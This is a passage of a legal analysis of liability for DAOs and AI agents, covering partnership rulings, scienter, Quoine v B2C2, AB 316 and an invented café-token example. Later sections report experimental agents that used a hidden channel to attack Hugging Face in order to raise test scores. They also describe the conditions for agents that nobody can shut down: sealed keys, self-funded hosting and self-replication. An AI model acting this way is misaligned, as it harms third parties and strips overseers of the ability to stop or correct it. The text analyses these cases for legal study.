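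Baker McKenzie's *Court Holds DAO May Be Sued as Person and Orders the Shutdown* (2023) calls the default judgment a very important precedent. Default judgments usually carry little weight because nobody argues the other side. This one deserves somewhat more weight on the definition of an association, which the outside briefs did contest, but less on the facts. For instance, Judge Orrick wrote that the founders had admitted running the platform unlawfully, but their settlement expressly contained no such admission.

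Orrick also did not decide which token holders had to pay. The same problem arose in Texas in March 2025, when a federal judge entered a default judgment against Bancor DAO, which runs a decentralized exchange. Corso (2025) reports in *Texas Court Rules Against Unresponsive Crypto DAO* that it was unclear who would pay any award.

### The objection to making voters liable

Commissioner Summer Mersinger agreed that the trading platform was illegal and that its founders should be held responsible, but she dissented because the CFTC had made them liable for voting. Mersinger (2022), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Summer K. Mersinger*, points out that the Commodity Exchange Act already sets out three ways to hold one person responsible for another's violation (agency, aiding and abetting, and control), and that membership of an association is not one of them. The CFTC had based liability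 for membership on two contract disputes and a suit over a broken leg, all between private parties under state law.

She also thought the rule treated token holders unfairly. If one holder votes on a proposal unrelated to derivatives law and another does not vote, only the voter becomes liable for the DAO's violations. Even someone who votes in favour of obeying the law risks liability, so the safest course for everyone is not to vote. Mersinger wanted the CFTC to consult the public before adopting such a rule. She wrote that it could instead have charged Bean and Kistner with aiding and abetting, because they had set up the DAO to continue a business they knew about.

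A lawyer writing for Global Law Experts replied that the founders would have been liable under either theory, and that the CFTC's rule was at least simple. That is a fair answer about the founders, but the choice of theory matters for an ordinary holder who cast one vote on an unrelated proposal. Aiding and abetting requires knowledge of the wrongdoing and an intention to assist it, while the CFTC's theory requires neither.

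Mersinger's objection about legal authority applies only to government penalties. Private plaintiffs who sue a DAO's members usually rely on state partnership law, and two federal judges in California have applied it.

### Every holder, or only the influential ones?

The first private case also concerned bZx. In November 2021 a hacker used a phishing email to get a bZx developer's keys and took about $55 million from users. Nineteen of those users, who had lost a total of $1.7 million, sued for negligence. The DAO had approved a compensation plan, but the plaintiffs alleged that full repayment under it would take thousands of years.

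In *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO* (2023), Judge Larry Burns of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California held that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged a general partnership among everyone who held the DAO's token. Holders could propose and vote on changes, and vote to distribute the treasury among themselves. The defendants objected that this would give every holder unlimited personal liability. Burns was unsympathetic because the founders had chosen not to register a company with limited liability and had said publicly that they wanted to escape regulation.

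Kistner stayed in the case along with two investment firms, Hashed International and AGE Crypto, although both firms denied ever holding the token. Burns dismissed bZeroX and another company because the complaint did not allege that either had held tokens or helped to manage the DAO. He dismissed Bean because Bean lived in Georgia and had too little connection with California for a court there to hear a state-law claim against him, even if he was a partner.

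Under Burns's approach, a user who lost money in the hack and also held a few governance tokens would be a partner in the business that harmed them. The defendants tried to use this to defeat the class action, but Burns thought the complaint left it unclear whether the plaintiffs had held any tokens.

Judge Vince Chhabria considered the same question in November 2024, in *Samuels v. Lido DAO*. Andrew Samuels had bought about 132 of the DAO's tokens on an exchange and sold them at a loss. Lido's founders appeared to be out of reach, so he also sued four investment firms, claiming they were partners in the DAO. He argued that only holders able to take a meaningful part in running Lido were partners, a narrower theory than the one in *Sarcuni*.

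Chhabria kept Paradigm in the case because it had bought 10 percent of the tokens and allegedly helped to guide the project's development and write its code. He also kept Andreessen Horowitz, which had spent $70 million and announced that it would take part in governance. Dragonfly was a closer call, but it stayed too because it had used its tokens to vote for a sale of more tokens to itself. Robot Ventures had bought tokens, and one of its founders had praised Lido. Chhabria dismissed it because the complaint did not allege that the firm took part in governance, but he said Samuels could try to add it back if evidence emerged that it had.

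Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz argued that partners are not liable under Section 12 of the Securities Act because it does not mention them, whereas Section 11, which covers false registration statements, makes an issuer's partners liable. Chhabria replied that the partnership itself was the seller under federal law, and that California law made the partners responsible for its debts.

He also took a broad view of when a DAO solicits a sale. Lido's staff had promoted the token's exchange listings and rising price on social media. Samuels did not have to show he had seen those posts, and Lido's interest in a higher token price was enough of a financial motive. If an AI agent's posts count as its operators' solicitation, this view would help café buyers who never read about the three shops.

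Both judges ruled only on motions to dismiss. Dechert's *Federal Court Holds DAO Members Can Be Treated as General Partners* warns against hasty conclusions from *Sarcuni* for this reason. A lawyer quoted by DL News makes the same point about *Lido*, where the ruling only allowed the case to continue. Chhabria wrote that the evidence might show a smaller partnership, perhaps only the founders, or a larger one of everyone who held a token. No later ruling appears to have settled who the partners were in either case.

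Cravath's *Dfinity’s Appellate Win Affirming Summary Judgment in Securities Class Action* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a California appeals court upheld judgment for the Dfinity Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that issued a governance token. According to Cravath, which represented Dfinity, the trial judge had rejected the argument that people who bought from a professional trading firm had in effect bought from the issuer. The ruling doesn't address partnership, but it suggests that some judges will be less receptive than Chhabria to claims by people who bought on an exchange.

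### Being sued, being a partner and voting

A DAO that can be sued may not be a partnership, and its voters may not be partners. Orrick had to decide only whether Ooki DAO was a "person" that could break the law and owe a penalty. A chess club can be an association in that sense without being a business for profit. Whether members must pay out of their own pockets is a separate question that depends on partnership law or a similar rule. Even if the group is a partnership, a court must still decide who belongs to it, and the authorities disagree on that question.

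| Case | What the group was | Who belonged to it | How far the case had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO (SEC, 2017) | An organization that could issue securities | Not decided | An investigation without charges |
| bZeroX founders (CFTC, 2022) | A for-profit association | Holders who had voted | A settlement |
| Ooki DAO (2023) | An association, and so a "person" | No individual's liability decided | A default judgment |
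| *Sarcuni* (2023) | Plausibly a partnership | Plausibly every holder | A motion to dismiss |
| *Samuels v. Lido DAO* (2024) | Plausibly a partnership | Plausibly holders with a meaningful role; final membership left open | A motion to dismiss |

Chhabria's approach fits best with the DAO Report. A small holder can be a passive investor while a large one helps manage the business, so the same token can be a security for one holder and evidence of partnership for another. If every holder were a partner with real control, as *Sarcuni* implies, it would be harder to explain why any of them needed securities law's protection.

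### Could the café agent's 200 holders be liable?

Holding the agent's token would be enough by itself for liability under *Sarcuni*, but probably not under *Lido* or the CFTC's theory. Winston & Strawn note that not every court accepts Burns's view. *Lido* is harder to apply here than it first appears. Chhabria could separate firms holding millions of tokens from people like Samuels, but the café agent's holders have half a percent each, so either all of them have a meaningful say or none does. A court would probably ask instead who proposed the agent's instructions, organized the votes and controlled the treasury.

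Voting on the agent's strategy is stronger evidence of partnership, because it is a way of managing the business. Suppose 110 holders vote to let the agent post without human approval, 40 vote against and 50 do not vote. The majority made the decision that led to the invented promise. But under the CFTC's theory the 40 are members too, and a partner who loses a vote is still liable for what the partnership does. The 50 who did not vote would escape liability. Mersinger's complaint is strongest here, because the people who tried to prevent the harm would be worse off than those who ignored it. A vote on the agent's profile picture would also make someone a member under the CFTC's theory, but would be poor evidence of partnership under *Lido*.

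How holders share in the fees also affects whether they are liable. California law presumes that a person who receives a share of a business's profits is a partner, with exceptions for payments such as wages and interest. Sharing gross income does not by itself create a partnership. If the agent's software sent each holder $50 straight from the trading fees, the holders could argue that they were sharing gross income. If the treasury first paid for the language model and other costs, then divided the remaining money among the holders, they would be sharing profits. Holders who both voted and received profits would have the weakest case against liability.

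The holders might argue that the AI agent ran itself. The company Dolphin argued similarly in the Lido case that Lido was only software and its votes were merely polls. Chhabria rejected this because Lido had a treasury, made decisions by vote and allegedly employed more than 70 people. Samuels was suing the people who ran one particular business with the software, so it did not matter that anyone could copy the code.

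An AI agent might need no employees, which would make Dolphin's argument more plausible. The case for calling the token holders partners would then depend mainly on whether their votes are binding. It is stronger if a successful vote automatically rewrites the agent's instructions, because the holders then run the agent as much as any board runs a company. It is weaker if the agent may consider their votes and do something else, because the holders then have less control.

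Partnership law determines who pays a debt, but the buyers must first prove that one exists. For a securities claim, they would need to show that the café token was a security, which the rulings on JENNER and pump.fun make difficult. A negligence claim like the one in *Sarcuni* would face another problem because the café's buyers entrusted nothing to the agent. Burns allowed the *Sarcuni* claim for purely financial loss because the users had deposited their tokens with a business that promised to keep them safe.

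The holders would be in a much worse position if the agent had offered the public a bet on the café's second shop, because the CFTC could then bring the same kind of case it brought against Ooki DAO. A single penalty at the 2023 rate would be more than 20 times the agent's fee income. The CFTC's present leadership may not want to pursue individual voters, but the order against Bean and Kistner shows how it could do so.

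Small holders are at less risk than these figures suggest. Many are anonymous, and suing someone with $50 in fees would cost more than the suit was likely to recover. The plaintiffs in *Sarcuni* sued the founders, their companies and two investment firms, and Samuels sued Lido and four investment firms. The most likely defendant is a professional investor that holds a large stake, announces its plans to help and then votes. If it had to pay damages, it could ask the other partners to contribute, but it would have to find them first.

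### What a legal entity changes

Proskauer's *DAO Deemed General Partnership in Negligence Suit over Crypto Hack* observes that *Sarcuni* gave DAOs a strong reason to become legal entities. The usual choice is a limited liability company (LLC), which owes its own debts, so its members normally risk only what they have invested. Under California's partnership statute, a group formed under a different statute, such as an LLC law, is not a partnership. If the 200 holders had put the agent into an LLC before the café launch, the buyers would have a claim against the company and its $10,000 treasury, but usually not against the members' own savings.

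Some states have statutes specifically for DAOs. JD Supra's *DAO or Dare* mentions Wyoming's law on DAO LLCs and Utah's DAO Act. Since July 2024, Wyoming has also offered a "decentralized unincorporated nonprofit association", or DUNA, for groups of at least 100 members with a common nonprofit purpose. A DUNA can own property, sue and be sued, and its members are not liable for its debts merely because they are members.

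The café agent's 200 holders would meet the minimum number of members for a DUNA, but they might not like its limits on paying members. A DUNA may earn money and pay members reasonable amounts for work, including voting, but it cannot distribute its profits to them as dividends. It therefore suits an agent whose fees cover its upkeep much better than one whose tokens people bought for income.

Neither form protects holders from all liability. The entity has to run the agent itself, because if it runs only the website, everyone else is as exposed as before. Lido's founders had set up companies for its website, but the companies disclaimed control of the DAO in their own documents, so Chhabria did not accept them as a substitute for the partnership. Forming an LLC also doesn't remove personal liability for a token that the agent launched before the LLC existed.

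Members are also responsible for their own actions. A holder who urges friends to buy the café token for a share of the fees may be a seller under *Pinter*, and one who dominates the LLC may be liable for controlling it. A holder's own company offers only partial protection. Paradigm argued that it could not be a partner because it was already a different kind of business, but California allows companies to be partners. Bean and Kistner's LLC did not protect them either, because the plaintiffs sued them personally as token holders.

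How courts in other states will treat a DUNA is less certain. They usually apply the law of the state where a company was formed to decide whether its members are liable, but no court appears to have tested this for a DUNA with anonymous members around the world. Registration does at least give buyers and regulators a named defendant and somewhere to send the lawsuit, so they don't have to deliver it through a chat box.

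For the café's buyers, that may be the only benefit. If the court awarded them $400,000 against an entity with $10,000, they would still be $390,000 short. Judges can make owners pay when the owners have abused a company's separate status, but they rarely do. Leaving the company with far too little money for its business is one sign of abuse, but it would be hard to justify making 200 people pay when each had received $50.

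## How can fault be proved when the software made the decision?

The café token's buyers could claim fraud without showing that the defendant was a seller. Unlike a claim over an unregistered sale, however, a fraud claim requires proof of what somebody knew or intended, and treating the AI agent as the owner's tool does not provide that proof.

### Intent, recklessness and carelessness

The main federal rule against securities fraud is the SEC's Rule 10b-5, which bans deception in connection with buying or selling a security. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court decided what state of mind the rule requires. The president of a small Chicago brokerage had taken customers' money for high-yield accounts that did not exist. He let nobody else open his mail, which helped him hide the scheme. The customers sued the firm's auditors, Ernst & Ernst, arguing that a careful audit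 would have uncovered this practice. They accused the auditors of negligence, not dishonesty, and lost. The Court held that the words "manipulative or deceptive" in the underlying statute refer to deliberate wrongdoing, so a plaintiff must prove that state of mind, called scienter.

In a footnote, the Court left open whether recklessness could be enough, and most federal courts have since accepted that it is. *Can AI Act With Scienter?* quotes a common definition of recklessness as "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care", worse than even inexcusable negligence, that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers. The defendant must have known of the danger, or it must have been too obvious to miss.

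The SEC has an easier option than the buyers do. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the Supreme Court held that two parts of Section 17(a) of the Securities Act do not require scienter. One of them covers obtaining money through a false statement when selling a security. If the café token was a security, the SEC could therefore pursue the operator for earning fees through a careless false statement, without proving that anyone lied. Most courts do not let private buyers sue under that section.

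### Who made the promise about the shops?

Rule 10b-5 makes a person liable for a false statement only if that person "made" it. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), investors sued a company that managed mutual funds over misleading statements in the funds' prospectuses. The Supreme Court held that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including what it says and whether to publish it. The funds were legally separate from the company and had issued the prospectuses, so the company was not the maker even if it had helped write them. The Court compared the company to a speechwriter, who drafts a speech but doesn't control what the speaker says.

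The AI agent resembles the speechwriter, except that nobody read the café posts before they were published. A court would probably ask who had the power to approve, change or delete them. It could instead say that nobody made the posts because nobody exercised authority over them, but then a company could avoid responsibility for its announcements by automating them. The owner probably had that power if the posts came from the café's account, and the operator probably did if they came from a launch bot's account.

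Neither the café's owner nor the operator had the state of mind that fraud requires. The owner knew that the café had no plans for three shops, but did not know that anyone had announced such plans. The operator's computers held the text of the posts, but nobody at the company knew anything about the café's plans.

Courts can sometimes infer that a company acted with scienter without identifying the guilty employee. In a 2008 decision about the equipment maker Tellabs, a federal appeals court imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. Officials who knew the truth must have approved such a dramatic announcement, so the inference of scienter would be strong. That inference fails when an AI agent issues the announcement, because it may have gone out without any official seeing it.

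The owner's position changes once they read the posts. In *Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019), an investment banker emailed prospective investors that a client had $10 million in "confirmed assets", although he knew the assets were nearly worthless. His boss had supplied the wording, so under *Janus* he was not the maker of the statement. The Supreme Court held him liable anyway, because knowingly sending false statements to investors is itself a fraudulent scheme. A café owner who finds the invented promise on Wednesday and shares it with customers is in much the same position, because the owner knows that the shops do not exist.

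If the owner wrote the promise, the AI agent hardly matters, and fraud depends on whether the owner meant to open the shops. A café owner who sincerely planned to expand and then ran out of money has broken a promise but not committed fraud.

### The program that sold ether at 250 times its price

The best-known attempt to find a state of mind behind a program's actions comes from a contract case in Singapore. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and was also its main market maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that customers always had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program set those offers using prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English trading firm, also made markets on Quoine's exchange, using software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost alone.

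The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) describes how Boonen's program worked. The program took the 20 best orders on the exchange, ignored the very small ones, and calculated a price. It then passed that price through a chain of trading strategies, each of which could adjust it. The chain needed a starting price, and Boonen foresaw that the exchange might sometimes have too few orders to supply one, so he added a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for each ether that B2C2 was selling.

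On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program, which lost its access to outside prices and stopped placing orders. Six days later the exchange had very few offers left. Two customers had borrowed ether to trade with, and the exchange's software classed them as unlikely to repay because it valued their positions using the few remaining offers. It automatically bought ether on their behalf at the best price available, which was B2C2's fallback price. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for 3,092 bitcoin. At the market rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

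Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because its customers had made a mistake. Under Singapore law, one side's mistake about the terms can undo a contract if the other side knew of it, but no human on either side had taken part in these trades.

The court ruled four to one for B2C2 on the contracts, deciding that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. Boonen's program was deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), and RPC's *Singapore Court of Appeal issues landmark decision in first cryptocurrency related trial* explains that such a program generally does only what its programmer told it to. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading*, the test was whether the programmer knew or should have known that only a mistaken party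 would accept the program's offer, and had acted to take advantage of that. Boonen had chosen the price to keep his program running. Asia Law Network adds that the customers were mistaken about how the platform worked, not about the terms of the contracts, so the doctrine of unilateral mistake would not have applied anyway.

The trial judge had looked only at what Boonen knew when he wrote the program. The appeal court also considered what he knew from then until each contract was made. Jonathan Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and he believed such a trader would have recognized a serious error at once.

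The majority's approach works because Boonen typed the number 10. A judge could ask him why, and his answer explained all 13 trades. But nobody typed "three shops" into the café's AI agent. The model developer trained a model on large amounts of text, the operator wrote general instructions, and the owner supplied a name, a ticker and a picture. All three helped to program the agent in some sense, but none of them could usefully explain why it promised three shops.

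Randomness is only part of the difficulty. An operator can make a language model nearly deterministic by setting it to choose the likeliest next word every time, but nobody could work out from the model's billions of numbers what it will say about a café. The court's approach depends on the programmer being able to foresee what the program will do, and repeatable output does not guarantee that.

The longer period is more useful to the café's buyers. If someone at the operator learned on Tuesday that the bot was inventing business plans and left it running, a court that followed *Quoine* could consider that knowledge for every sale from then on. The decision does not bind American judges and concerned contractual mistake, not fraud, but they could borrow the idea.

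### The vanishing defendant

Joseph Hall, a partner at the American law firm Davis Polk, thinks AI agents threaten securities law at a more basic level. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026) summarizes his argument, which he calls "the vanishing defendant". Liability, disclosure and enforcement depend on connecting conduct to people and judging "their intent and control". An AI agent can form a plan and pursue it for a long time without a person directing each step, so there may be no human decision for a court to examine.

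In another article in the same series, Hall applies this to market manipulation. Davis Polk quotes the observation that the law in this area has always assumed "an actor whose intent is to mislead the market". In spoofing, for example, a trader places orders and plans to cancel them before anyone can accept them. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so only the trader's intent distinguishes spoofing from legitimate trading. If an AI agent discovers by trial and error that placing and cancelling orders moves the price, it may do everything a spoofer does without any person having planned it.

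Hall published the first of these arguments in June 2026. The next month, experimental agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had been testing the agents' hacking skills in what it believed was an isolated environment. In *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, Constantin (2026) describes a lawsuit in which the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) says that about 1,200 agents communicated through a hidden channel and about 700 joined the attack. They were seeking data that would improve their test scores. OpenAI had run the tests without the filters meant to stop high-risk hacking. But the law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that nobody had tasked the agents with breaching a real company.

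In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks how regulators could respond to a similar incident in finance, and whether anything could substitute for scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

LASST sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in in September 2026, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, followed on 16 November. LASST relies on California's anti-hacking statute, which applies to people who "knowingly" access a computer without permission, so it must connect someone's knowledge to the break-in. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports LASST's allegation that OpenAI already knew its agents were out of control. Bot Mutiny's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Attack* (2026) quotes Bonta's similar allegation that the company "knowingly tested a dangerous product". OpenAI calls LASST's suit "completely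 without merit" and says California is singling it out over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

Both suits allege fault in the decision to run the test instead of in the attack itself. The café's buyers could likewise ask what the operator knew when it connected a language model to a public account. This answers Hall's argument only for conduct that somebody could have foreseen. Even then, showing that the operator knew the agent was unreliable would not show that it knew a particular statement was false.

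### Should the law stop asking about intent?

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose to close that gap by asking about something other than the software's intent. They start with why the law considers intent at all. It excuses honest mistakes partly to protect people's freedom, and partly because harsher rules would deter them from useful activities. In the United States, for example, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, because otherwise people would be afraid to criticize the powerful. These reasons don't apply to a program, which has no freedom to protect and cannot be afraid.

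They recommend that courts presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of what it does. They also recommend that, where the law would require a human to have acted recklessly, knowingly or on purpose, the people who design, maintain or use the program should have to meet a standard of reasonable care. Where the law already imposes strict liability, it would continue to do so. Their general principle is that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human with an AI agent.

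In the café's case, the second rule would replace an almost unanswerable question with a manageable one. A judge would ask whether a careful operator would have let a language model publish business plans that nobody had approved. The answer is probably no, so the owner would have a better chance, at least on a first launch.

Part of their argument is weaker than it looks, because the café owner would have to pay and can be frightened even if the program cannot. A rule that treats carelessness as fraud could deter people from using AI agents for harmless purposes, which is the effect the intent requirement exists to avoid. The rule seems easier to justify against a company that runs an agent for thousands of customers than against someone who used one once.

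American courts also could not adopt the proposal for Rule 10b-5 unless Congress amended the statute, because *Hochfelder* rejected negligence based on the statute's wording. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill that Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in December 2023. It would have replaced scienter with strict liability for breaches of securities law involving AI, unless the person responsible had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

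Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, instead list factors for deciding when a court should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional under a particular legal rule. According to the law firm Jones Walker's summary of their reasoning, courts already infer intent from behaviour because they can't see inside anyone's mind, and they attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. That is a good reply to the view that intent has to be a private experience. But when a court attributes fraud to a company, it normally relies on the intent of an employee. The café case has no such employee, so a court would have to create the intent itself.

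### When is it reckless to use an unreliable agent?

Buyers can prove fault under existing law by showing that deploying the agent was itself reckless. *Can AI Act With Scienter?* raises this possibility for companies that use AI to draft disclosure documents for investors.

The failure rate matters here. Suppose the operator knew that the model invented a plan in one of every twenty promotional posts, the rate imagined earlier. A launch with ten posts would have about a 40 percent chance of including at least one invented plan (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Over 1,000 launches, the operator should expect buyers to read something false in about 400. If the rate were one post in a thousand, the chance would be about 1 percent per launch, or about ten launches in 1,000.

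The operator would reply that it never knew which posts were false. Every large business knows that some of its statements will turn out to be wrong, and a company that builds a skyscraper knows that some workers will probably get hurt but does not intend to hurt them. This is a fair answer to an accusation of intent but a weaker answer to one of recklessness, which depends on how large and obvious the danger was and how far the defendant departed from ordinary care. An operator looks reckless if it knew of the 40 percent figure, could have added an approval button in an afternoon, and did nothing. It looks careless at most if it had reduced the figure to 1 percent and labelled its posts as unverified.

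The café owner probably knew only that chatbots sometimes make things up. Using a popular service with that knowledge is hardly an extreme departure from ordinary care. It would be different if the chatbot had already made up a plan for the owner's previous token.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

AB 316, a California law (*Civil Code section 1714.46*), stops defendants in civil cases from blaming an AI system's autonomy. It applies to the model developer, the operator and the café owner, who can still raise any other defence, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

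The California Legislature acted before any court had tested the autonomy defence, as its *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) acknowledges. The document gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on navigation software, which then misreads a road closure and accelerates into a pedestrian. The company could not blame the software's "decision" to accelerate. But the pedestrian would still have to prove that the company owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused the injuries.

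TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked imposing strict liability for any harm linked to AI. The final wording largely addresses this objection, and *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* (Hancock, 2026) concludes that the law does not create strict liability. The law may change very little. The café's operator cannot argue that the bot acted on its own, but can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what it would do, and in many cases the two arguments will rest on the same evidence.

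AB 316 also does not relieve the plaintiff of proving the defendant's state of mind. A defendant who says "I did not know about the posts" is denying something the plaintiff has to prove, not blaming the AI. Rule 10b-5 is federal law, so a California statute cannot change what it requires. AB 316 would help the café's buyers mainly in a California negligence suit, where their larger problem is that they lost only money.

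### What evidence would show fault?

The prompt shows what the owner asked for. If it said "make people think we're expanding", the invented shops would look like the owner's idea. The operator's standing instructions to the model matter just as much. A line such as "always give holders a reason to expect growth" would make the promise look like a predictable result. Buyers would also want the test results, complaints about other tokens, and any records of which employees saw them and when.

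Those records may not exist. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes two incidents with an agent called OpenClaw, including the deletion of a user's inbox. In both, it was hard to establish what the agent had done and why, because it left few records and did not behave the same way every time. An expert who gives the café's bot the same prompt again may get a post about a loyalty card instead. But the expert could run the prompt a thousand times and count how often the bot invents a business plan. That count would do little to explain why this post appeared, but it would help considerably in judging how foreseeable the post was.

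The blockchain also helps by recording the time of every purchase. If a complaint reached the operator at noon on Tuesday, the buyers can identify which sales came afterwards.

A warning in a company's records does not prove that anyone read it. *Ordinary Weaknesses, Machine-Speed Consequences* (2026) says that warning signs existed in the Hugging Face attack but did not reach a human quickly enough. An unread alert is good evidence of a careless system but not of intent. Jurors may be less forgiving, however. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that they may treat an agent's unexpected conduct as a foreseeable sign of inadequate safeguards.

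Federal procedure makes this harder for the buyers. Since 1995, a private plaintiff suing for securities fraud under Rule 10b-5 has had to state facts in the complaint that create a "strong inference" of scienter. The plaintiff usually cannot demand the defendant's documents until the judge decides whether the complaint is good enough. Before the café's buyers could see the operator's logs, they would therefore need to show what the operator knew. Their best evidence would be public, such as the same bot's false promises about earlier tokens and the replies complaining about them.

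### Can someone commit a crime without intending the result?

Prosecutors face the same difficulty and must meet a higher standard of proof. Wire fraud requires an intent to defraud, and criminal breaches of the securities laws must be willful, which generally means the defendant knew the conduct was wrong. A café owner who never saw the posts has committed neither crime. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* predicts that prosecutors and courts will struggle when an AI agent commits the misconduct, and suggests the government may turn to civil statutes instead.

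Some crimes require only recklessness, and Just Security uses three cases to show how much proving it depends on earlier warnings. Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto killed three people, arguing that executives had known the fuel tank was dangerous and chosen to save money. The jury acquitted the company. When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found no basis for charging the car company and charged the backup driver, who had been distracted by a streaming device. In California, Marjorie Knoller was convicted after her dogs killed a neighbour, having ignored advice to muzzle them and about 30 earlier incidents.

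The three cases suggest whom a prosecutor would examine first, although all of them involved deaths and federal fraud law has no offence of recklessly losing other people's money. An owner whose only job was to approve each post, and who approved them all without reading them, resembles the backup driver, though inattention alone would not amount to fraud. An operator that had received 30 complaints about invented promises resembles Knoller.

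That operator could also face a fraud charge on the theory of willful blindness, which treats deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The Supreme Court said in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, that the defendant must have believed a fact was highly probable and taken deliberate steps to avoid learning it. An operator that never thought about false promises does not meet this test, but one that told its staff to stop reading complaints because reading them would create a record might well meet it. For wire fraud, prosecutors would still have to convince a jury that the operator intended buyers to be deceived.

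Congress could lower these requirements. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties have called for makers and users of advanced AI models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

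## What if nobody controls the AI agent?

In every case so far, somebody could have stopped the AI agent, even if nobody did in time. Some developers want to build agents that no one can stop. Such an agent could keep launching tokens and collecting fees even if its maker later wanted to stop it, and a judge who ordered a shutdown would have nobody to send the order to.

### What would it take?

An agent is beyond human control only if no person holds the keys to its wallet, it pays for its own hosting, nobody can change its code, and no company can cut off its language model.

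Developers usually put the agent's keys out of reach with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer chip. The agent creates its keys inside, and the machine's owner can neither read them nor alter the program, but can still unplug the machine. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the hardware can also issue a certificate showing which program ran.

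*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an agent can pay for its own hosting when its expected income covers the cost of the model, computers, other tools, transaction charges and failed attempts. It mentions a model that, according to its developer, costs about a dollar an hour to run. At that price, the café token's $20,000 in trading fees would pay to run an agent for more than two years. The agent must also start new copies of itself faster than other people can shut them down.

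The last condition rules out a rented model. But as Hu and Rong (2026) point out in *Is Decentralized AI Governable*, a developer cannot recall copies of a model it has released for download.

### How close are existing agents?

The best-documented attempt to create AI agents that nobody controls is Spore.fun, which Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied it for four months. Each agent kept its keys in sealed hardware, launched a token on pump.fun and paid for hosting out of its own treasury. If the token's value reached $500,000, the agent could create offspring with tokens of their own. If not, the agent's code shut it down. The first agent had 13 descendants over four generations. By May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet.

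People could still intervene. When automated traders kept buying up new tokens as soon as they appeared, the developers rewrote the launch procedure twice. They also had a kill switch, and X could suspend the agents' accounts. *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) later stated that even the developers could not terminate an agent, but the earlier account probably deserves more weight because it draws on interviews with them. A court should also be cautious when a project says that nobody can stop its agents, since this may be advertising.

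Agents have struggled to support themselves by ordinary work. One in the *OpenLife* (2026) experiment took 85 days to earn its first $5, when a stranger bought its book of essays. Launching tokens pays much better, and Clawnch's agents earned $1.3 million from it within days. Qu and colleagues note that most agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, typically meme coins. So the agents most likely to outlast their operators are also likely to be issuing tokens.

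None of these agents clearly meets all four conditions. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) finds that today's agents ultimately depend on a human who holds the legal identity, bank account or keys. Hyperdimensional's *on the loose*, written after the attack on Hugging Face, argues that the most advanced models may already have the abilities they would need to run independently. Both can be right, because a model may have those abilities before anyone sets it up to use them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without permission, but they were running on OpenAI's machines, which people could have switched off.

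### Losing control and giving it up

People can lose control of an agent by accident. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes owners who die or lose their keys, and DAOs whose members stop taking part. The agent keeps trading, and nothing on the blockchain shows that control has been lost. If the agent runs out of money, anyone can revive it with a deposit. A claim against a dead owner's estate would have to rest on something the owner did or failed to do while alive, such as making no arrangements for an agent that could run for years. An heir who finds the keys and leaves the agent running is its new operator.

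Other people give up control on purpose. A Hyperdimensional essay describes meeting people, some of them wealthy, who intend to release self-sustaining agents, either as performance art or because they believe computation can never be unsafe. No American statute appears to make this a crime now, but the essay suggests that it may one day be one.

Buyers could still argue that releasing the agent was negligent. An off switch is easy to keep, and an operator who knows that language models can generate made-up promises can foresee needing one. The operator might reply that giving up control often protects people, as when Clanker locks a pool's contents so that no creator can take them. But a locked pool follows a fixed formula, and its creator gives up the power to take buyers' money, whereas someone who seals an agent that writes its own business plans gives up the power to correct it. In that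 case the release itself looks like the wrongful act, and the operator's later inability to control the agent is a poor excuse.

The buyers would also have to show that an off switch would have prevented their losses. It probably would have if the agent had promoted the token for a month, but it might not have helped with PARADOX and the twelve tokens that followed, because Aether and Clanker launched them all in 28 minutes. In many states, the economic loss rule would defeat the negligence claim anyway.

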